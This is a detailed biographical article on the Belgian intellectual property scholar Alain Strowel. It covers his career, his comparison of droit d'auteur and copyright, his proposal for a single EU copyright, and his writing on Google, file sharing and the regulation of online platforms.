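# Alain Strowel: career and work of a Belgian copyright scholar

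## Education, university posts and practice at the Brussels bar

Alain Strowel is a Belgian professor of intellectual property and media law at UCLouvain, a French-speaking university, and has been a member of the Brussels bar since 1988. He has worked mostly on copyright, the branch of intellectual property that covers creative works. His first book compared continental European and Anglo-American copyright law, and he has since written about search engines, online platforms and artificial intelligence.

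*Copyright*, in the strict sense, is the Anglo-American body of law on copying and using creative works, though English also uses the word for any law of this kind. *Droit d'auteur* ("author's right") is the continental European counterpart, which lawyers there build around the person of the creator. Both grant exclusive rights. The holder of an *exclusive right* can permit or forbid a use, so a novelist can refuse a film adaptation whatever the producer offers. A *remuneration right* is weaker because it lets the holder collect money for a use but not stop it. A musician is in roughly this position when a European radio station plays their commercial recording. Legislators sometimes make such a right *unwaivable*, so the creator cannot sign it away.

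The fullest account of Strowel's career is his own undated biography on IPdigIT, a blog he runs with colleagues. The records other institutions have kept mostly match it, with small differences in dates.

### Education

Strowel took degrees at UCLouvain in law (1983), economics (1984) and philosophy (1985), and also earned a postgraduate diploma in European integration from the Europa Institute of the University of Amsterdam in 1985. *Alain Strowel*, the member's page at the European learned society Academia Europaea, also lists a 1985 scholarship for a doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence. Strowel's own biography does not mention Florence, and the doctorate eventually came from UCLouvain, so the scholarship may have led to little.

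Between 1988 and 1991 Strowel held research scholarships in Munich at the Max Planck institute for patent, copyright and competition law, now the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. There he drafted his doctoral thesis, a comparison of droit d'auteur and copyright. UCLouvain awarded him the doctorate in 1992, and the thesis came out as a book in 1993.

Strowel became an assistant in law at Saint-Louis, a small university in Brussels, in September 1985 and, according to Academia Europaea, held the post without a break until February 1993. He was admitted to the bar in 1988, the year his Munich scholarships began.

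### Saint-Louis and UCLouvain

Strowel became a professor at Saint-Louis in March 1993 and *professeur ordinaire*, the Belgian rank of full professor, in 2011. Strowel's courses there have included intellectual property, media law and the economic analysis of intellectual property.

Strowel's first professorship coincided with a reform of Belgian copyright law in June 1994, when a new act replaced one from 1886. In their *Préface* to a collection of Strowel's essays, Julien Cabay and Jane Ginsburg (2022) write that he contributed actively to the new law. Cabay teaches in Brussels and Liège, and Ginsburg at Columbia in New York. They wrote the preface at Strowel's request and are openly admiring, but they support this claim with a parliamentary committee report of 1993–94 that records his repeated interventions in the debates.

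The start of the UCLouvain post is harder to date. Academia Europaea's *Alain Strowel – Biography*, a curriculum vitae from October 2012, gives Saint-Louis as his home university and mentions teaching in master's programmes at Liège, Maastricht, Munich and a Brussels college, but not at UCLouvain. UCLouvain's *Questions approfondies relatives aux droits intellectuels* (2013), a course description for 2013–14, lists Strowel as the only teacher of a thirty-hour course in Louvain-la-Neuve. That puts the start between late 2012 and the second term of 2013–14, when the course ran. The course listing does not show what kind of appointment it was or whether the contract was older than the course.

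The course covered one question from patent law, such as access to medicines, one from copyright on the internet and one from trademarks. It admitted master's students in management, biochemistry and ecology as well as law students. UCLouvain's catalogue for 2024–25 still lists Strowel as teaching it, under the same course code but a new title, *Droits intellectuels et nouvelles technologies* (2024).

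For about ten years, Strowel worked for two universities. They had cooperated for decades and, according to *Université Saint-Louis* by ECOOM, a Flemish research-monitoring centre, announced a merger in 2017. The merger needed legislation, which the parliament of Belgium's French-speaking Community passed in December 2022 as the *Décret organisant la fusion entre l'Université catholique de Louvain et l'Université Saint-Louis*. It took effect on 14 September 2023, when, as UCLouvain announced, Saint-Louis became one of its eight campuses under the name UCLouvain Saint-Louis Bruxelles. Buildings and staff stayed where they were. Strowel continued to teach there. UCLouvain's *Droit de la propriété intellectuelle* (2023) describes an introductory course he taught on the Brussels campus in the first year after the merger. According to UCLouvain's programme, he also helped open a study day there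 in January 2025 on the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries. Because of the merger, older biographies list two universities for Strowel and recent ones list only one.

Strowel's professorship and degrees are from UCLouvain, which is easily confused with KU Leuven because Louvain is the French name for Leuven. According to the course directory My Mooc, the two were a single Catholic University of Leuven until it split along language lines in 1968. The Dutch-speaking half stayed in Leuven as KU Leuven, and most of the French-speaking half moved to a new site at Louvain-la-Neuve from 1972. The University of Geneva's English-language speaker page, *Alain Strowel*, lists Strowel as a full professor at the "Catholic University of Leuven", which most readers will take to mean KU Leuven. Strowel did also teach a master's course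 on design law at KU Leuven, which ended in 2020. Strowel's Saint-Louis University also shares its name with another institution, and a list of members in ALLEA's *Intellectual Property Rights* wrongly places it in the United States.

### Teaching elsewhere

In Belgium, Strowel has also taught at Namur and Liège. The University of Liège's *Alain Strowel* (2012) lists him for two courses there in 2012–13, one on copyright and new technologies and one on intellectual property and competition law. His posts abroad span a quarter of a century, according to the dates IPdigIT gives.

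| Years | Institution | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | University of Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso | Invited professor, master's programme in business law |
| 1996–2011 | Universities of Nijmegen (Netherlands) and Essex (UK) | Postgraduate programme in European business law |
| 2000 | Columbia Law School, New York | Visiting scholar for three months; contributed to a course on international copyright law |
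| 2009 | Bond University, Australia | Course on global intellectual property law |
| 2009–2013 | Maastricht University, Netherlands | Course comparing intellectual property litigation across countries |
| 2020–2021 | Weizenbaum Institute, Berlin | Research fellow |

Strowel was teaching at the Munich Intellectual Property Law Center by October 2012, and the later biography still lists a master's course there on the practice of copyright law. The table omits this post because no source gives a starting year.

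Sources give different dates for Strowel's time in Berlin. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Alain Strowel* records a four-month fellowship, from September to December 2020, in a research group on shifts in how norms are made. Strowel's own biography gives 2020–2021, as do two shorter ones, Principles for Data Economy's *Alain Strowel* and re-imagine.eu's *Why europe*. The institute is probably the more reliable source on its own appointments, and the longer dates may just refer to the academic year.

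### Legal practice

Strowel has combined teaching with practice from the start. No source names a firm for his first years at the bar. From 1996 to 2001 he worked in the Brussels intellectual property department of the Dutch firm NautaDutilh, and from 2001 to 2014 in the Brussels office of the American firm Covington & Burling. By 2012 he was "of counsel" at Covington, a title that usually means a senior lawyer attached to a firm without being a partner, and he worked mainly on digital copyright and trademarks. Since 2020 he has been a partner at Pierstone, which specialises in technology and data.

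Strowel's Academia Europaea page, last edited in June 2021, still lists him at Covington "2001 - present". The entry was already out of date by then, because his biography for that year's Principles for a Data Economy conference lists Pierstone instead.

IPdigIT describes Strowel as a Brussels *avocat* since 1988, with no interruption, but names no firm for the years between 2014 and 2020. He may have practised alone in that period, or practised less as his teaching at UCLouvain grew, though nothing on record confirms either.

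There is little information about Strowel's clients. The commercial directory Legal 500 lists Strowel and Patrice Vanderbeeken as co-heads of the firm's data team in its entry *Pierstone*, and as leaders of the intellectual property team in another entry. It names Toyota's EU headquarters and Strada Partners as key clients of the data team, but does not link either of them, or any court case, to Strowel personally. Its entry on the firm's non-profit work says Strowel stands out for assisting clients in the technology and software industry, "including various trade associations". This is relevant to readers of Strowel's work on platforms and AI because these industries have a direct stake in the rules it discusses. Without named clients or cases, however, it does not support conclusions about any particular opinion.

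Strowel still held both main posts in 2026. The Parliament Magazine's speaker page *Alain Strowel*, linked to an April event on intellectual property in Brussels policy, lists him as a professor at UCLouvain and senior partner at Pierstone.

Strowel also decides disputes over internet addresses. A trademark owner who believes that someone has registered an address in bad faith can file a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, instead of going to court. An independent panel of one or three experts then decides whether the holder must transfer the address. Strowel sits on such panels for WIPO and under the separate Belgian procedure for addresses ending in ".be". He was doing both by October 2012, and the 2021 conference biography still mentions both.

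Strowel has written studies for Belgian and European institutions on the patenting of software, the technical locks that publishers put on digital files, and ways for small firms to earn money from their intellectual property. A 2021 study for the European Commission dealt with AI in the creative sectors. He has also spoken as an expert at the European Parliament, taken part in WIPO's educational programmes, and lists missions to countries including Indonesia, Lebanon and Benin.

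### Journals, a blog and learned societies

According to the Weizenbaum Institute, Strowel has published more than 250 articles. Strowel also belongs to the editorial boards of four law journals: *Auteurs & Media* (Belgium), *Propriétés intellectuelles* (Paris), *Les Cahiers de propriété intellectuelle* (Montréal) and *Computer Law Review International* (Cologne). These journals fairly reflect Strowel's readership, which is mostly French-speaking lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic, though the Cologne journal covers technology law in English. IPdigIT gives no dates for the board positions, so it is uncertain whether Strowel held all four in 2026.

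The IPdigIT blog began as, or soon became, a teaching tool. In his 2012 curriculum vitae, Strowel describes it as a site that a few colleagues with backgrounds in law and economics run so that students can learn interactively. The blog also carries commentary on new policy. Strowel's post *La nouvelle stratégie européenne pour les données et le Livre blanc sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* discusses the white paper on AI that the European Commission published in February 2020.

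Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scholars, elected Strowel to its law section in 2012. From 2012 to 2019 he sat on the board of the Academy of European Law in Trier, which trains practising lawyers and judges. His memberships include the International Literary and Artistic Association (ALAI), a long-established copyright body, and the European Law Institute.

The most substantial of these roles was at ALLEA, the Berlin-based federation of European academies of sciences. Strowel joined its working group on intellectual property in 2011 or 2012 (biographies differ) and chaired it from 2019. The group advised on how patents and copyright affect research, including open access to journals, patents on stem-cell work and, in later years, AI and data. It no longer exists in that form, so biographies that still call Strowel its chair are out of date. ALLEA finished a reorganisation in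 September 2025 and moved some of the group's activities to a new task force, "Protecting and Sharing Data", which ALLEA's *Task Forces* lists as active until at least 2027.

The European Copyright Society, which dates from January 2012, is a group of academics who publish joint opinions on copyright questions, often while a case is pending. No stakeholder funds or instructs the society, according to its *Opinion on The Reference to the CJEU in Case C-466/12 Svensson* (2013), which addressed a case about hyperlinks before the EU's Court of Justice. Cabay and Ginsburg credit Strowel with a leading role in the society but give no office or dates, and in his own biography he claims only to be active there.

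## The thesis comparing droit d'auteur and copyright

Strowel's thesis, *Droit d'auteur et copyright* (1993), runs to 722 pages, and its subtitle, *Divergences et convergences*, summarises most of the argument. It challenges a contrast that French-speaking lawyers learn early. On this account, droit d'auteur protects a person by recognising a natural right in whatever they create, while copyright protects a trade through a privilege that legislators grant because the public wants books. *Propriété intellectuelle et société de l'information*, from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treats the difference as common knowledge and traces droit d'auteur to the natural rights of man.

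Strowel's main claim, as Cabay and Ginsburg summarise it in their *Préface*, was that the opposition between droit d'auteur and copyright is often a caricature. He accepted that the differences are real, but argued that a proper comparison must also show the many similarities between the two laws. Events at the time gave this view some support. The United States had recently joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which requires members to let authors claim their works and object to harmful distortions. Europe's first copyright directive, in 1991, followed the American lead in protecting computer programs. Under that directive, the employer owns the economic rights (the rights to exploit a work for money) in a program that an employee writes, unless their contract says otherwise. The Netherlands, a droit d'auteur country, gives employers the rights in other works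 as well, as Hugenholtz points out in *The Wittem Group’s European Copyright Code*.

### Ownership, moral rights and contracts

Strowel still finds a real divide on three points: who first owns a work, moral rights, and authors' contracts.

In France, employees are the first owners of what they write, even if the employer hired them to write it. French courts soften this rule by treating the employment contract as if it included a transfer of the rights the business needs. In Britain and Ireland, the employer owns the work from the start.

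*Moral rights* are an author's personal rights in a work, such as the right to be named and to object to its distortion. In droit d'auteur countries, they stay with the author after someone else acquires the economic rights. American law protects them only in part, according to Baudel's *Le droit d'auteur français et le copyright américain* (1998).

Under French law, the parties to a copyright transfer should specify which uses it covers, and under German and Dutch law a vague transfer covers only what its purpose requires. Common-law countries leave much more to the parties. The title of Strowel's later chapter on the comparison means "convergence of rights, different regulation of contracts", so he may think the two systems still differ most on contracts. He also contributed to *Copyright Contracts Tomorrow*, a collection on the contract rules in the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

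From these three points he concludes that copyright is usually about the work as a commercial good and droit d'auteur about the person who made it. This is close to the textbook contrast, and a sceptic could fairly say that the thesis corrects that contrast more than it overturns it. He adds "usually" because copyright does take account of authors, and did so in the eighteenth century, but their claims seldom prevail over the trade in their work.

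The difference between droit d'auteur and copyright would matter if, for example, a staff reporter wrote a signed article criticising a medical treatment and the publisher later rewrote it as praise, leaving the reporter's name on it.

In London, the publisher owns the copyright from the start. British law also gives reporters no right to be named or to object to distortion when they write articles for a newspaper, so they have almost no rights under copyright law.

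In Brussels, the reporter starts out as the owner, and the newspaper has to get its rights by agreement. This was easy, because the Belgian journalists' collective agreement, which De Clerck (1994) reproduces in *Projet de loi relatif au droit d'auteur, aux droits voisins*, gave the press company the product of the journalist's work. The two publishers therefore end up in much the same position on ownership, but they differ on rewriting. The Belgian agreement let journalists decide whether to sign an article after an essential change, and the company needed their permission to pass signed articles to third parties. The reporter could also invoke the moral right against a version that damaged their honour or reputation.

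### Reception and later disagreement

The legal scholar Pollaud-Dullian reviewed the thesis in 1994 and wrote that it gave readers everything they needed to think about the future of droit d'auteur, which called for a comparative approach. Cabay and Ginsburg quote the review and add that the demonstration was masterly and the book still an authority nearly thirty years later. The quotation and their own praise carry somewhat less weight because they were writing a preface at Strowel's request, and Cabay regularly collaborates with him, including on a chapter for an international copyright treatise (Cabay, Strowel and Corbet, 2018). They also mention that the book had sold out and was due to become available again, which is slightly better evidence of demand for it.

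Baudel gives more independent support, finding that French and American law started from different ideas but were converging in both statutes and judgments. Others keep the opposition at the centre. Piriou, in *The Author's Right to Intellectual Property*, defends the personal bond that moral rights create between authors and their works. Baldwin, in *The Copyright Wars*, presents three centuries of history as a struggle between lasting claims for authors, as in continental Europe, and cheap access for the public. Baldwin's account depends on the two traditions being fairly distinct, though neither work attacks Strowel directly.

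Strowel's historical work contains a possible answer. His 1994 article in *Liberté, propriété, originalité*, later the first chapter of his 2022 collection, examines the origins of droit d'auteur. In the collection he contrasts two French Enlightenment philosophers. Diderot wanted to define an author's private rights in a work, while Condorcet put the progress of knowledge first and thought it depended on public access. If both positions were present in Paris before the Revolution, the tension Baldwin describes existed within France as well as between the two sides of the Atlantic. This doesn't show that the two positions were equally strong in each country, and Baldwin's argument depends on their relative strength.

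Strowel pursued the history further in *Of Authors and Origins*, a 1994 essay collection he edited with Brad Sherman. The essays cover how literary property and authorship developed together, how far copyright belongs to a particular culture, and how the two traditions compare. Lawyers still use the two traditions as reference points. For example, in 2023 the French copyright review RIDA published an article by Zhe Dai, who teaches law in Guangdong, on a system "between" droit d'auteur and copyright.

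### The Belgian act of 1994

The thesis was still recent when Strowel joined the parliamentary debates on the 1994 act, and De Clerck's committee report shows how much comparison went into the drafting. The committee had a note on how six foreign laws, including the Dutch and the British, treated works by employees. The bill left copyright with the employee, who could transfer the economic rights to the employer, but reversed this rule for software.

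A group of experts advised the committee on each article of the bill, and at one point they themselves relied on the old contrast between droit d'auteur and copyright. They wanted to remove the long list of definitions at the start of the bill because, they argued, such lists belong in English-speaking countries, where they stop judges from reading statutes too narrowly. They thought Belgian judges deserved more trust. The committee agreed unanimously.

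Moral rights were a harder issue. The experts proposed that authors could not waive them wholesale but could agree to a specific change. Frank Gotzen, one of the experts, gave the example of an architect who lets an owner enlarge the door in a protected façade. Even after a waiver, authors could still oppose changes that harmed their honour or reputation.

The experts disagreed over a right of withdrawal, which would let authors withdraw a work from circulation if they paid compensation. Carine Doutrelepont, who supported it, cited a Jewish playwright in Germany who had asked a theatre company not to perform a play in towns where there had been racist incidents. The court agreed and set fairly low compensation, and the company staged another of the playwright's plays. Alain Berenboom feared that authors would use the right as a pretext to leave a contract for better terms elsewhere. Most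 of the experts and the minister opposed the right, and the final act does not include it.

By 2015 Strowel thought that most of the 1994 act had aged well, but not its exceptions, which allow some uses without permission, such as some copying for teaching. In an interview that he republished in *L'avenir du droit d'auteur au-delà de la stratégie de la Commission européenne*, Strowel (2015) called the arrangement of the exceptions needlessly complicated and doubted that ordinary users could tell what the law allowed. The 1886 act had about twenty articles, while by 2015 Belgium's economic code had more than 150 on copyright and related rights.

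### The Wittem code

From 2002 to 2010 Strowel worked on a model copyright law for Europe with the Wittem Group, which brought together scholars from the droit d'auteur and copyright traditions and excluded industry and other interested parties. Seven of the scholars, including Strowel, drafted the 28 articles of the group's *European Copyright Code*. According to the code's introduction, he was rapporteur for the chapter on moral rights.

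The code addresses all three of his divides, and the drafters sought a compromise on each. The author is the first owner, but the economic rights in an employee's work pass to the employer unless the two agree otherwise. The rules on contracts combine the French demand for detail with the German and Dutch rule about purpose. Strowel's chapter gives authors the right to decide on first publication, to be named and to object to distortion. They can agree not to use these rights if their consent is limited, unequivocal and informed. The publisher in the earlier example could therefore ask the reporter to accept a particular rewriting, but could not get a blanket waiver on the first day of work. Authors cannot enforce a moral right where doing so would disproportionately harm other people's interests.

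The code's treatment of exceptions is partly based on US law. European laws tend to have a closed list of exceptions, while US law has *fair use*, an open-ended defence that allows some uses of a work without permission. The drafters kept a list but let courts allow comparable uses, if those uses don't interfere with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm its owner.

Ginsburg published a detailed critique of the code in 2011. Hugenholtz, another drafter, replies that it overlooked the project's limited scope, since the group meant to cover only the core of copyright law. The exchange makes Ginsburg's later praise for Strowel look less automatic. No legislature has adopted the code, and Cabay and Ginsburg say that it fizzled out.

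### A single EU copyright

Strowel's 2022 collection of updated articles, *Le droit d'auteur européen en transition numérique*, ends with a plea for a single European copyright law, a question on which the Wittem Group took no position. EU directives have brought national laws closer together, but a songwriter still holds a separate right in each member state. In a review of the book published under the same title in Agence Europe, Olivier Jehin highlights one practical benefit, that a single right would let a court issue one injunction against an infringement across the whole EU.

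Strowel would start with a non-binding code that restates the existing directives and judgments. A regulation could then create an optional EU right. Since the Lisbon Treaty, Article 118 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has let the EU create intellectual property rights valid throughout its territory. This requires Parliament's agreement, but only a qualified majority of national governments.

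Anyone who chose the EU right would have to give up the national ones. Strowel compares this to *preemption* in the United States, where federal copyright displaces the older common-law copyright. The parallel is loose because preemption applies whether or not the owner chooses it.

He also borrows registration from the United States, but makes it optional because the Berne Convention bars countries from making protection depend on formalities. Strowel writes that nobody has seriously challenged the benefits of optional registration. In a footnote, Cabay and Ginsburg accept this for the procedural advantages but not for remedies. They cite strong criticism, including Ginsburg's own work, of the American rule that reserves some remedies for owners who have registered. His third borrowing is a statement of principles to guide the courts, like the clause in the US Constitution that ties copyright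 to the progress of knowledge.

Van Eechoud, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, argues that an EU right on top of the national ones would add another layer and leave the problems of territorial rights unsolved. Strowel's condition, the surrender of national rights, partly answers this objection because no work would have both kinds of protection. But the national systems would remain for everyone who stayed out, and a film producer who sells rights country by country might see little reason to join.

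The old divides also make uniform law harder to achieve. Martin-Prat (2014), in *The Future of Copyright in Europe*, pointed to differences between British and French law on authorship, ownership and the transfer of rights. The United Kingdom has since left the EU, but Ireland keeps a rule on employees' works similar to the British one. Rahmatian (2016), in *European Copyright Inside or Outside the European Union*, rejects the aim itself and argues that more uniform law does not necessarily bring Europeans closer together. This objection is harder for Strowel to answer because he calls himself a committed European and treats integration as a reason for the project.

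Politics may be the biggest obstacle to a single EU copyright. In 2015 Strowel supported the idea but conceded that it was probably unreasonable in the short term. He said a regulation could take more than five years to pass, and that neither politicians nor the Commission's bureaucracy cared about anything that far off. The European Commission had raised the idea of an optional EU right in 2011, but van Eechoud found about a decade later that it had gained little political support. Academics have kept asking for a single right. *Territoriality Policy Recommendations*, from an EU-funded research project, concludes that the idea "merits serious consideration", and the European Copyright Society (2023) reminded Commissioner Thierry Breton that it had recommended such a right in several earlier papers.

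## From file sharing and Google to the regulation of platforms

After his thesis, Strowel moved from comparing legal systems to studying companies that carry other people's works. His 2001 book with the intellectual property scholar Estelle Derclaye still dealt with new kinds of material (software, databases and multimedia). By the end of the decade he was writing about file-sharing programs, internet access providers and, above all, Google.

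### File sharing

In peer-to-peer file sharing, users copy music and films directly from one another's computers. Suing them one at a time is slow, so copyright owners also sued the firms that supplied the software. These cases depend on *secondary liability*, which makes a company legally responsible for its users' infringements.

Strowel edited a collection on file sharing in 2009 and wrote a chapter with Vicky Hanley on when a person who links to infringing material is liable. In the review *Peer-to-peer File Sharing*, Liljeström (2011) reports that this chapter and two others on case law all found that countries used different doctrines but reached similar results, leaving few loopholes for anyone who shared files or helped others to do so. Strowel had found much the same convergence in his thesis.

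Closing the loopholes did not stop the copying. Rebecca Giblin found that copyright owners had won every major case against the software providers, but that the number of file-sharing programs then grew exponentially. The 2009 collection also covered alternatives to litigation. Alexander Peukert proposed that owners choose between selling works commercially and joining a levy-funded scheme, which would in effect replace an exclusive right with a right to remuneration.

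Strowel was more interested in France's "graduated response", a system of warnings before sanctions. IPdigIT's *La riposte graduée est-ce la bonne réponse* (2010) announced a conference on whether Belgium should adopt a similar system. His fullest analysis of the subject is a chapter in Stamatoudi's *Copyright Enforcement and the Internet* (2010).

Under the French system, copyright owners' agents reported the internet addresses of suspected infringers to a new public authority, HADOPI. HADOPI obtained the subscriber's name from the access provider and sent a warning. If it detected another infringement within six months, it could send a second warning and tell the subscriber to secure the connection. After that it could pass the file to a prosecutor, and a criminal judge could suspend the subscriber's internet access for up to a year. Subscribers who had not infringed copyright but had clearly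 neglected to secure their connection risked a one-month suspension.

The first version of the law let HADOPI disconnect people itself. France's Constitutional Council struck this down in June 2009 because freedom of expression covers internet access and only a judge may restrict it. Strowel found this view of internet access "almost irrefutable" but thought a suspension could still be lawful if it was proportionate. The sanction was easier to justify because it came after two warnings and applied only to repeat infringers. He doubted that the European Court of Human Rights would accept suspending a journalist's access. He also noted that people could go online elsewhere, which made a suspension less harsh but also less effective. As one improvement, he suggested slowing the connection down and leaving basic services such as messaging available.

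He drew partly on the arbitration of disputes over internet addresses, which he knew as a panellist. That system and the French one are both quick and cheap, and both rely on an intermediary to carry out the decision. The French system, however, was meant mainly to educate users before any dispute reached a court.

Strowel concluded that a system that eliminated all piracy would threaten personal liberty and innovation, so the aim should be to raise the expected cost of infringing. He thought the warnings were worth trying, but that little would change unless access providers gained something from policing their customers. He expected copyright to matter less in future business models, and saw no reason to worry if authors were paid in other ways.

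The evidence on whether the warnings worked is mixed. *Graduated response beyond the copyright balance*, a legal and economic study, calls the system's efficiency "dubious" and criticises the pressure it puts on access providers. Spitz (2018) takes the opposite view in *Survey shows that the French graduated response fights online copyright infringement efficiently*, but relies on a survey by HADOPI, which had an obvious interest in a favourable result.

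### Google and the limits of the law

In a 2008 chapter in *Google et les nouveaux services en ligne*, Strowel argued that publishers had traditionally used copyright to make access depend on payment, and had little interest in withholding works. Google offered free access and earned its money from advertisers, without necessarily giving the content's producers a share. In 2006, its AdWords system, which sells advertisements tied to search terms, brought in more than 98% of its $10.6 billion revenue. Strowel also remarked that Google seemed to enjoy testing the limits of the law.

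*Quand Google défie le droit* ("When Google defies the law"), a short book from 2011, develops this over seven chapters. Strowel was then of counsel at Covington & Burling, an affiliation he gave in his 2008 and 2010 chapters. No source connects him with Google or its opponents in the disputes he discusses.

| Google service | Legal conflict | Situation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Books | Scanning protected books without the authors' consent | A French court had ruled against Google; a New York judge had rejected a settlement |
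| Google News | Using newspapers' headlines and extracts without payment | Belgian publishers had won at first instance and on appeal |
| YouTube and Google TV | Users uploading films and programmes without permission | A US judge had ruled for YouTube; the media group Viacom had appealed |
| Google Images | Showing small copies of photographs in search results | Google had won in the United States, Germany and France |
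| AdWords | Selling trademarks as keywords, sometimes to sellers of imitations | The EU's Court of Justice had not held Google directly liable, but advertisers could be |
| Web search | Secret ranking criteria and possible favouring of Google's own services | The European Commission was investigating |
| Street View and user data | Photographing homes and collecting data from private Wi-Fi networks | The French privacy authority had fined Google €100,000 |

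Much of the book concerns whether Google must ask first or may act and let people object later. For Google Books, it scanned before asking. *When Google challenges the law* (2011), an account of the book from the Université de Liège, where Strowel taught, describes a French case brought by the publisher La Martinière. In 2009 the court held that copyright requires prior permission. The two sides settled in August 2011, agreeing that the publisher would choose which books Google could scan and receive part of the income.

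In the United States, Google tried to settle a class action by authors and publishers. The agreement went far beyond the dispute and included rules for "orphan works", whose owners nobody can find. In a Paris talk on *Google Books*, Strowel (2010) had warned of "private ordering", in which companies write rules that should come from public authorities. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011, partly because he considered orphan works a matter for the legislature. Strowel (2012), in *Google Livres (I)*, welcomed the decision under a subtitle calling for an end to the enlistment of "the dead and foreigners" through lawsuits and contracts. The case continued, and in 2015 an American appeals court accepted the scanning as fair use, so Google did not need prior consent in the United States.

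Copiepresse, which manages rights for Belgium's French- and German-language newspapers, sued Google over Google News in 2006. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Brussels court ruled for the publishers in February 2007 but cut the penalty for delay from €1 million to €25,000 a day. Strowel called the overall result a draw because he doubted that the publishers would earn anything from their victory. He also argued that Google infringed moral rights by leaving out journalists' names and breaking up a newspaper's editorial line. Moral rights, which are much weaker in English-speaking countries, were one of the three divides in his thesis. In July 2011 Google removed the French-language newspapers from its general search results as well, and Strowel told the Université de Liège that this could be an abuse of its dominant position.

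Strowel was more favourable to Google on other services. Lambrecht (2012), in *Quand Google défie le droit, par Alain Strowel*, reports that Strowel approved of the Google Images rulings because copyright should not hold back search tools, provided they take some precautions. Strowel also opposed expensive duties for companies that host users' material. In the book, he plays down the privacy risk of Street View as long as Google blurs faces and number plates, since a picture of a house is not personal data. This is hard to reconcile with the Liège account, in which he says that Google should in principle ask every property owner, although that would be unmanageable.

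### A transparent internet of good quality

The book's subtitle is a plea for "a transparent internet of good quality". For Strowel, transparency starts with users being able to tell advertisements from search results. His 2008 chapter gives the example of an August 2007 search for the *Moniteur belge*, Belgium's official gazette, which returned an unrelated commercial site at the top.

Strowel's bigger demand concerned Google's ranking of search results. Google kept its criteria secret, reportedly about 300 of them, on the grounds that publishing them would help people cheat. Strowel feared that such a powerful filter could keep marginal views from being heard. He wanted public authorities to have access to it so that they could monitor its effects, and suggested that one of them might supervise the algorithm. This would partly answer Google's objection, because an inspector can examine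 the criteria without publishing them.

What he means by quality is less clear. The Liège account links it to contracts that Google was starting to sign to pay producers of good content. He also insists that users of free services give up personal data in exchange.

Lambrecht, then a researcher at UCLouvain, would put openness first, because code that anyone can inspect and modify is transparent, and Linux and Wikipedia show that open projects can produce good work. Lambrecht also doubts that search engines confuse advertising and information more than newspapers or television do, and notes that some scholars think neutral search is impossible. The review is friendly and appears on the blog Strowel helps to run, but Lambrecht disagrees with him on substance. The case for openness is weakest for search itself, since Wikia Search, the open search engine Lambrecht mentions, closed before anyone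 could tell whether it would resist manipulation.

By 2014 Strowel thought the copyright disputes were giving way to agreements. In *Les plateformes d'information*, a Paris talk, Strowel (2014) turned to the problems, mainly with personal data, competition and tax, that arose as platforms entered other markets.

### Copyright and freedom of expression

Copyright can restrict what people say because it can stop them from reproducing what others have written. Strowel thinks the law already deals with most of this conflict. In his 2022 collection, as the *Préface* explains, he argues that copyright's general principles and exceptions leave later creators enough room to express themselves using other people's works. He compares his view with *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a twenty-year extension of copyright and found that copyright has built-in free-speech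 safeguards. He adds that a ban on copying enriches the culture by making others create something themselves.

The strongest objection is that these internal limits may be too narrow, especially in Europe. One of the safeguards in *Eldred* was fair use, which most European laws lack. Lambrecht raises this problem in connection with Google Images. Strowel approved of letting Google show thumbnails, but German law had no suitable exception, so the court had to reject the claim against Google as an abuse of rights. The argument about creativity also overlooks critics who want to show how a particular photograph misleads people, since they need that photograph and can't use a new one instead.

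In response, Strowel would redefine the rights themselves, limiting the reproduction right to uses of a work "as a work", which would exclude purely technical copies. He had earlier sought a similar result through new exceptions in the Wittem code. He addresses the proposal to judges because he does not expect legislators to act. It would help search engines more than it would help the critic, whose use of the photograph is hardly technical. By proposing this change, he also concedes part of the objection, since the change would be unnecessary if the existing limits were wide enough.

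### Disinformation and the duties of platforms

*Net neutrality* is the principle that access providers should treat all internet traffic alike. Strowel organised a conference on it at the European Parliament in February 2012, according to IPdigIT, and a book followed in 2013. His earlier idea of slowing down infringers' connections is in some tension with this principle, although it targeted individual subscribers rather than a type of traffic. The EU's Court of Justice had already limited what copyright owners could demand in November 2011, when it refused to let the Belgian collecting society SABAM force an access provider to filter all its customers' traffic.

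Strowel then turned to false information with his colleague Enguerrand Marique. *La régulation des fake news et avis factices sur les plateformes* (Marique and Strowel, 2019) compares political disinformation with fake reviews of products and services. Disinformation pollutes public debate, while a fake review usually harms or flatters one business, so the two need remedies on different scales. Marique and Strowel want the law to deal only with the worst abuses and to leave parody alone. They also want it to target platforms instead of users, with duties that may depend on a platform's size.

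They review several ways of doing this:

- Germany gave large social networks 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and set fines of up to €50 million. Critics feared that this would lead networks to remove too much.
- France let a judge act within 48 hours against misleading claims that could distort an election, if someone was spreading them deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. Marique and Strowel thought the law dealt mainly with foreign interference and did less about falsehoods that spread among ordinary users.
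- The EU relied on a voluntary code. In February 2019 the European Commission complained that Facebook, Google and Twitter had not supplied enough information about their progress.

A Belgian expert group had advised against new legislation, but Marique and Strowel call it naive to rule this out when states organise disinformation. They prefer to change the design of platforms so that poor information becomes more expensive to spread. Platforms could limit automatic amplification, stop rewarding falsehoods with advertising revenue, give researchers data and let users adjust the algorithms. In 2010 Strowel had wanted to raise the cost of infringing for individual users, and he now applied the same economic reasoning to the companies. However, someone still has to decide which information is poor, and a design that slows down falsehoods may slow down unpopular opinions too.

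The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, includes some of these ideas. It puts the heaviest duties on the largest platforms, which must assess the risks their services create and give approved researchers access to data.

Many of the companies that have to obey such rules are based outside Europe. In *Souveraineté européenne dans le numérique*, Strowel (2023) examines computer chips, cybersecurity and data regulation, and argues that the EU wants more autonomy but still depends on global supply chains and powerful foreign firms. He expects globalisation to continue, though security concerns are slowing it in Europe and the United States.

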